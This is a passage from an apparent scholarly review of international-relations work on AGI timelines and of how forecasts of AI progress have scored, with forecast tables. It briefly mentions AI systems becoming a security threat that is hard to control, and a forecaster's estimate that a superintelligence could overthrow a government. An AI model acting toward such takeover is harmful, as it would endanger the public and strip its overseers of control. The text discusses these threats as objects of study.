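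He proposes some limits instead. No intelligence can predict a coin toss if it lacks the necessary information. A brilliant weapon design still needs factories, trained soldiers and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things. Karl Mueller of RAND similarly expects armies and economies to need more than a few years to absorb AGI. These limits seem sound and fit the history of military technology well. They apply more to the effects of takeoff than to takeoff itself, because an AI could improve very quickly inside a data centre while armies changed slowly.

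Fearon's argument also depends on timing more than it appears to. Whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050 matters little to him, but how much time a threatened state has to respond does matter, because hiding more submarines or securing a command network takes years. His case is strongest for countries that already have well-protected arsenals, and he acknowledges that time to adjust would help conventional defense.

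Fearon and Mueller give little attention to the most worrying possible result of a fast takeoff, which is that AI systems themselves become a threat to security. Fearon writes that he has no considered views on such systems. Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI starting wars independently as unlikely and avoidable in the near term. Brundage, who comes from AI policy, does discuss how hard these systems are to understand and control. Fearon and Mueller's omission is understandable, since IR studies what states do to one another, but the risk they leave out is one of the main reasons people worry about takeoff.

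### Telling aversion from other grounds for doubt

Scholars may doubt an AI timeline because they are averse to forecasting, find the evidence about AI weak, find the definition vague, or consider AI outside their field. If aversion is the reason, they should accept conditional claims but reject dated ones, and cite past failures of prediction more than evidence about AI. Anyone who thinks such forecasts are impossible should also object to "AGI will not arrive before 2041" as much as to "AGI will arrive by 2027".

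Lindsay fails this last test for aversion because he makes the negative forecast himself. Mueller makes a milder one, ruling out AGI before the 2030s. Kreps, Vaynman and Volpe give dates with little sign of discomfort. The remaining papers, by Weisiger, Dumbacher and Fearon, do have the form that aversion would produce, since they make many claims about what AGI would do and none about when it will come.

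The form alone cannot establish why a scholar does not forecast AI. Weisiger says he lacks the expertise, and there is no reason to doubt him. That is not quite a full explanation, because a scholar who cannot forecast AI can still report AI researchers' forecasts, much as someone writing about climate and conflict can use a climatologist's projections. But Weisiger's question did not require a date, and his essay is only a few pages long, so he had to leave things out.

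The objections offer little evidence that an aversion to forecasting lies behind them. Weisiger, Lindsay, Dumbacher, Kreps, Fearon and Mueller do not mention the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War, or Tetlock's finding that experts forecast badly. The history they cite is mostly about threats that people exaggerated. Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, though many feared they would. Lindsay says that talk of catastrophic cyberwar drew attention away from ordinary espionage. Dumbacher notes that people have often made misleading comparisons between new information technologies and nuclear weapons. Kannegieter, who is not an IR scholar, recalls the domino theory, the Cold War belief that if one country fell to communism its neighbours would follow.

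These examples show people exaggerating change, whereas the experts of 1989 underestimated it. The lesson is reasonable to apply to AI, but the examples were selected, and nobody has counted how often warnings about new technologies turned out to be too mild.

Fearon comes closest to the discipline's older scepticism about prediction. He argues that even an AGI could not predict whether the United States and China will go to war in 2028, because too many invisible interactions affect the outcome. He adds that probabilities would not help much in military matters, because without real test data nobody could tell whether the forecasts were any good. Mueller also expects decisions for war to remain among the hardest things for AGI to predict. Kreps disagrees with both, and hopes that AGI will calm crises by helping governments to anticipate how others will react. Their dispute is about whether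 AI can forecast politics rather than whether people can forecast AI. Fearon is right that no system could be certain about 2028. His doubts about probabilities are less convincing now that AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters on short-range questions, although a single great-power war would still be very hard to forecast.

Some scholars in the field attack prediction more generally. Katzenstein (2025), in *"An Imaginary Knowledge of the Perfect Truth" Meets the Risk-Uncertainty Conundrum*, renews his complaint that the field neglects real uncertainty. Singh, reviewing Katzenstein's book *Entanglements in World Politics*, writes of the "persistent humiliation of expert prediction", with the war in Ukraine among the examples. A reader who agrees with them should distrust any probability for AGI by 2032, including Lindsay's estimate of zero.

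On this evidence, most of the published doubts are ordinary disagreements about AI and war. Aversion to forecasting may still explain why some scholars don't discuss dates. Those who dislike the whole subject probably wrote nothing about it, and their reasons are unknown.

### AGI in refereed journals

None of the main texts discussed so far shows how journals treat such claims. Perry World House published Weisiger, Lindsay and Dumbacher online. The RAND volume's editors say they only lightly edited its papers. Zweibelson's article is poor evidence about mainstream IR because its publisher, Marine Corps University Press, serves a largely military readership.

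Refereed articles tend to address AI timelines and takeoff indirectly. Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce a special issue on AI and decisions to go to war, and make clear that it concerns existing technologies. Sticher, in *War and peace in the age of AI*, argues that the debate over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a subtler transformation already under way. *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of short essays by several scholars, examines how people mythologise and hype AI in war. *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, calls AGI in its full title an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

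Scholars have good reasons to write about existing AI systems, which they can study and which governments already use. But if AGI arrived in the early 2030s, research confined to the AI of 2025 would be of limited help. One attempt to bring AGI into IR theory, *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), is a preprint, which authors can post without review. It classifies forms of AGI using the discipline's distinction between high politics, which concerns war and survival, and low politics, which concerns matters such as trade and welfare.

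No refereed IR article from 2025 or 2026 appears to be built around a dated forecast of AGI. This does not show that reviewers are harsher on AI timelines than on other forecasts, because articles built around a dated forecast are rare on every subject. Fomin and colleagues counted about one in 206. At that rate, if IR journals had published 100 articles on AGI, there would be about a 61% chance that none was built around a dated forecast.

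Publication delays probably matter more for this topic than usual. An article about AGI by 2027 submitted in early 2025 might not have appeared until 2026 or later, after several generations of AI systems had become outdated. An online essay can appear within weeks, which may be why the liveliest exchanges took place outside the journals.

No author seems to have publicly described how an IR journal reviewed a manuscript about AGI, and no editor seems to have explained a policy on AI timelines. There is also no published referee report that objects to an AGI date. A claim that reviewers reject this work would currently rest on the discipline's general reputation, and a claim that they treat it fairly would have no better support.

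### Caution about long-range claims and the reply to it

Scholars have good reasons to want more support for a claim about AGI in 2032 than for one about next year's election. Forecasts are generally less accurate over longer periods, and AGI has never happened, so forecasters have no base rate to start from.

Acting on a wrong forecast can do harm too. Kannegieter warns that leaders who believe an existential contest will be settled within three years could justify almost anything, including nationalising laboratories and excluding foreign researchers. Mueller argues that a government might even attack a rival's AI facilities because it believed AGI was near, whether or not it was. He advises whoever is leading the race not to oversell what AGI can do.

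One reply to forecasting aversion is that a government cannot avoid having some expectation about AGI. If it ignores the forecasts and plans as before, it is assuming that AI will not change much during the life of the plan. The CIA made a similar assumption about the Soviet Union in 1986, when Robert Gates declined to spend resources on the possibility of fundamental change there. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, urges governments to prepare for a full range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argue that strategy should allow for several paths that AI might take. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that superintelligence could come within three to five years if models keep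 improving predictably as they grow.

Governments cannot prepare for everything, however, and they cannot decide what to pay for from a list of scenarios without probabilities. Suppose that a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion if AGI arrived by 2032. It is worth the money if the chance of AGI by then is above 2%. A minister who thought this unlikely, at 5%, should still pay, while one who agreed with Lindsay should not. A strike on another country's data centres could start a major war, so justifying one would take far stronger evidence. How much evidence to demand for a forecast therefore depends on the action it is meant to justify.

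Mueller also argues that AI forecasters themselves assume continuity. He finds it remarkable that so many of them predict breathtaking technological change but take for granted that the United States and China will remain bitter rivals. He writes that both countries will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives, and that their relations could change as well.

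## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but forecasts of smaller advances in AI have been coming due for several years. If forecasters had usually expected too much, scholars would have good reason to distrust their longer-range AI timelines.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts gave probabilities on questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. ChatGPT came out a month after they finished. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that came due first. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

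| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures appear to be the probability each group gave to progress being at least as fast as it was, which the institute looked up afterwards. Fast progress should surprise well-calibrated forecasters about as often as slow progress does, so their figures should average about 50%, not 100%. The experts' average was half of that 50%, and the superforecasters' was a fifth of it. Both groups expected too little progress, but the four mistakes were hardly independent, since the same advances in language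 models lay behind all of them.

The experts may have done better on AI because they understood it better, but the climate questions suggest that enthusiasm for their own subject may also explain some of their success. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

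The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual but did not beat the trend rule.

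Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had begun a smaller contest in 2021, in which forecasters predicted future scores on MATH, MMLU and two other benchmarks. In the first year, the forecasters he had commissioned badly underestimated progress. Steinhardt reported in the blog post *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) that machine-learning researchers came closer in the second year, while superforecasters again expected too little progress. But the superforecasters in that comparison came from the XPT, so it isn't independent evidence against them.

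### Newer rounds, from 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organisers recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so a sceptic would have expected them to overestimate progress.

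| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
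| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was closer to the truth than "no change" on every row but the last. That is better than Tetlock's experts or the XPT's individual forecasters did, although "no change" is easy to beat in a field that changes this quickly. The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Three of these questions had a clear answer, and OpenAI raised the rating each time. The median forecasts of 60%, 30% and 65% have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on every question.

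The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of computer scientists, economists, people from industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. One question uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long various software tasks take skilled people, then finds the length of task that an AI system completes with a given success rate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the longest task that AI completes 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Even if the figure then doubled only every seven months, the average rate since 2019, it would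 pass 6.5 hours by the end of December.

The panel was more divided about mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. An OpenAI system solved one of the seven in 88 hours in the autumn of 2026, about fourteen years before the deadline, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). A forecast of 30% therefore gets a Brier score of 0.49.

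### The dated claims of *AI 2027*

Most scenarios are too vague to score. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *AI 2027* by including dates and numbers for AI progress from 2025 onwards. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have a probability well below half, so if AGI did not arrive in 2027, that would not by itself discredit their forecast.

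The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the speed predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. For example, OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion by October 2025, whereas the scenario had a leading company reaching it in June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The scenario gave the leading American company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real lead seems to have been two months at most.

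The forecasters graded themselves, and their choice of method affects the result. A simple average over the fifteen predictions would have given 75%, but the project averaged by category, which gave a lower figure, because seven of the fifteen were about computing power. One of the scenario's supporting graphs also contained an error. Progress on METR's measure was 66% as fast as the published graph predicted but 104% as fast as a corrected version predicted, so the same facts can look like a clear miss or a hit. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) added a note that newer data put the overall pace nearer 75%.

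The forecasters' own timelines lengthened during 2025, then shortened in early 2026. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers was late 2029. In April it moved to mid-2028. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that part of the revision came from faster measured progress. But Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task that such an AI would need to handle from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. If the task length AI can handle doubles steadily every four months, as he estimates, this reduction brings the date forward by about six months. That part of the revision was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length of task would be enough.

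Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the newest and largest revision on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They place this milestone roughly at the point where a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

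They changed their minds because of a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By their reckoning, that put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. The evidence is striking, but it concerns one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. AI would be speeding up progress by about 1.2 times at the low end of that range and about 2.5 times at the high end. In July the forecast was running late and in November it was running early, so it is probably less certain than either grade makes it look.

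### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about AI's performance on well-defined tasks. They include forecasts for the XPT's mathematics questions, Cybench and the Millennium Prize. Superforecasters may also have underestimated how soon AI would match them at forecasting. Their median date for AI to beat them on the benchmark ForecastBench was 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), and AI had drawn level by July 2026.

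Forecasts of AI's effects on the wider world have more often been premature. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents in 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a very poor sample, and executives who sell AI made some of them, but they resemble many of the claims that reach IR scholars through the news.

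People can also overestimate how much AI is helping them. In an experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

The division has exceptions. Forecasters overestimated SWE-bench scores, which measure ability, and badly underestimated revenue, which depends on people finding AI worth paying for. Other scorecards are harder to classify this way. The annual State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its forecasts since 2018, but a count of hits means little without knowing how likely each event looked beforehand.

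Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* has done reasonably well so far. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that freely available models would fade. This error matters for the essay's geopolitical argument, since a country will find it harder to keep a lead if its rivals can download models nearly as good as its own.

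The forecasts scored so far give little reason to adjust all predictions of AI progress for hype. A scholar who assumed that AI forecasts predict progress too early, and adjusted the XPT's forecasts accordingly, would have made them less accurate. Such an adjustment makes more sense for claims about how soon AI will transform jobs, armies or states, which IR scholars have disputed most.

### Benchmarks and wars as forecasting questions

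The AI questions covered longer periods than the geopolitical ones in the IARPA tournament, which stayed open for about three months on average. The survey about 2025 covered a year, and the Olympiad result came almost three years after the XPT closed. Yet the one-year benchmark forecasts were good, probably because forecasters could extend a regular trend, which diplomacy doesn't offer. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010.

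Expecting no change works well on most questions about coups, borders or wars, but it is almost sure to fail on an AI benchmark, where it is safer to assume that the trend will continue. Superforecasters had developed their skills on geopolitical questions, which may be why their 2022 forecasts of AI progress were so low.

Forecasts of benchmark scores are also easier to judge than forecasts of a "use of force", but AI forecasts can still be hard to score. In the survey about 2025, one of the four questions about risk ratings had no answer because OpenAI stopped rating that risk, and Epoch AI had to raise the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

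A larger difference is that the respondents to the AI survey were given the questions, so they never had to guess that Cybench would matter. A scholar who asks what AI will do to world politics has to guess what will matter, as forecasters do when they write outlooks for the coming year. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 such outlooks, and only 16% named the event that went on to move markets.

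### From test scores to AGI

Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their review for RAND and checked the text themselves. They mainly argue that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI, and that skill on short-term, clear questions may not carry over to a long-term, vague one. Earlier predictions of human-level AI are not much help, because in an analysis of 95 of them, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past forecasts that had already failed.

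The XPT partly tests whether skill at short-run forecasting carries over to the long run. The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Similarly, in the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. We therefore can't use people's accuracy in forecasting benchmarks to decide which group to believe about AGI.

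People can also agree about next year's test scores and disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, who has argued for much longer timelines, differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues give several reasons to doubt the benchmarks. Developers train their models with popular tests in mind, and some test questions leak into the training data. When GPT-4 was shown MMLU questions with an answer option missing, it guessed the missing option correctly 57% of the time. Abilities are also uneven, so a system that outdoes people in 80% of fields might be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what the other 20% involve.

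Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question asks about adoption as well as ability, but 69 years is a large gap between two questions that sound so similar.

Because there is no agreed test for AGI, forecasters have had to choose who decides whether it exists. One XPT question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. LEAP's question depends on whether most of its own panellists agree that AGI exists. Both rules are clear, but they measure opinion. The superforecasters' 2.3% for the Olympiad is a reason to be wary of very low probabilities about AI, including their own 1% and Lindsay's "approximately zero" by 2041, though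 it doesn't show how much higher those probabilities should be.

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to pick scenarios worth preparing for, instead of debating exact probabilities. Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber gave IR scholars similar advice in 2000, and both recommendations have the same weakness.

### Timelines at the end of 2026

Timelines have shortened on most measures. The median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, and Metaculus users moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Several well-known forecasters then moved much further in November 2026. Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports the estimate of Christiano, a veteran AI safety researcher, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

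| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Median about 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
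| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |

Different definitions do not explain this spread, because Patel sets a higher standard than LEAP but expects AI to meet it about twenty years sooner. The LEAP medians also make AGI seem closer than the experts expect, because the typical expert gave only an 80% chance that it would arrive before 2100. Adjusting for this gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Erdil, the sceptic in the November debate, gives about a 20% chance of a more demanding event happening ten years sooner than that.

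Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI systems were much less useful because they couldn't learn on the job. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. The essay of 13 November gives two main reasons for his change of view. The first is that AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The second is that AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

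The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has become good at proofs but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel agrees but replies that AI research depends less on new theory than mathematics does, because a company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and a tireless system can try a great many. Patel seems right about what companies want. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, while testing a training recipe at full scale can take an expensive run, so progress in mathematics may overstate how well AI will do at AI research.

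Erdil doubts this step. A fast takeoff driven by software alone would require AI to keep finding large improvements with fixed amounts of computing power and data. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too thin to justify a probability of more than 10% to 20% over the next three years.

The November revisions are not independent. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's study of Anthropic, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their timelines in response to it and many others remaining sceptical. If METR's estimate proves too high, several forecasts will be wrong for the same reason.

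Some of the disagreement can soon be tested. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. The scores will only partly settle the disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 is 50% and Erdil's is 20%. If such AI arrives by then, the odds should shift by a factor of 2.5 towards Kokotajlo's view. If it does not, they should shift by a factor of only 1.6 towards Erdil's, so someone who began equally confident in both views should end up about 62% confident in Erdil's.
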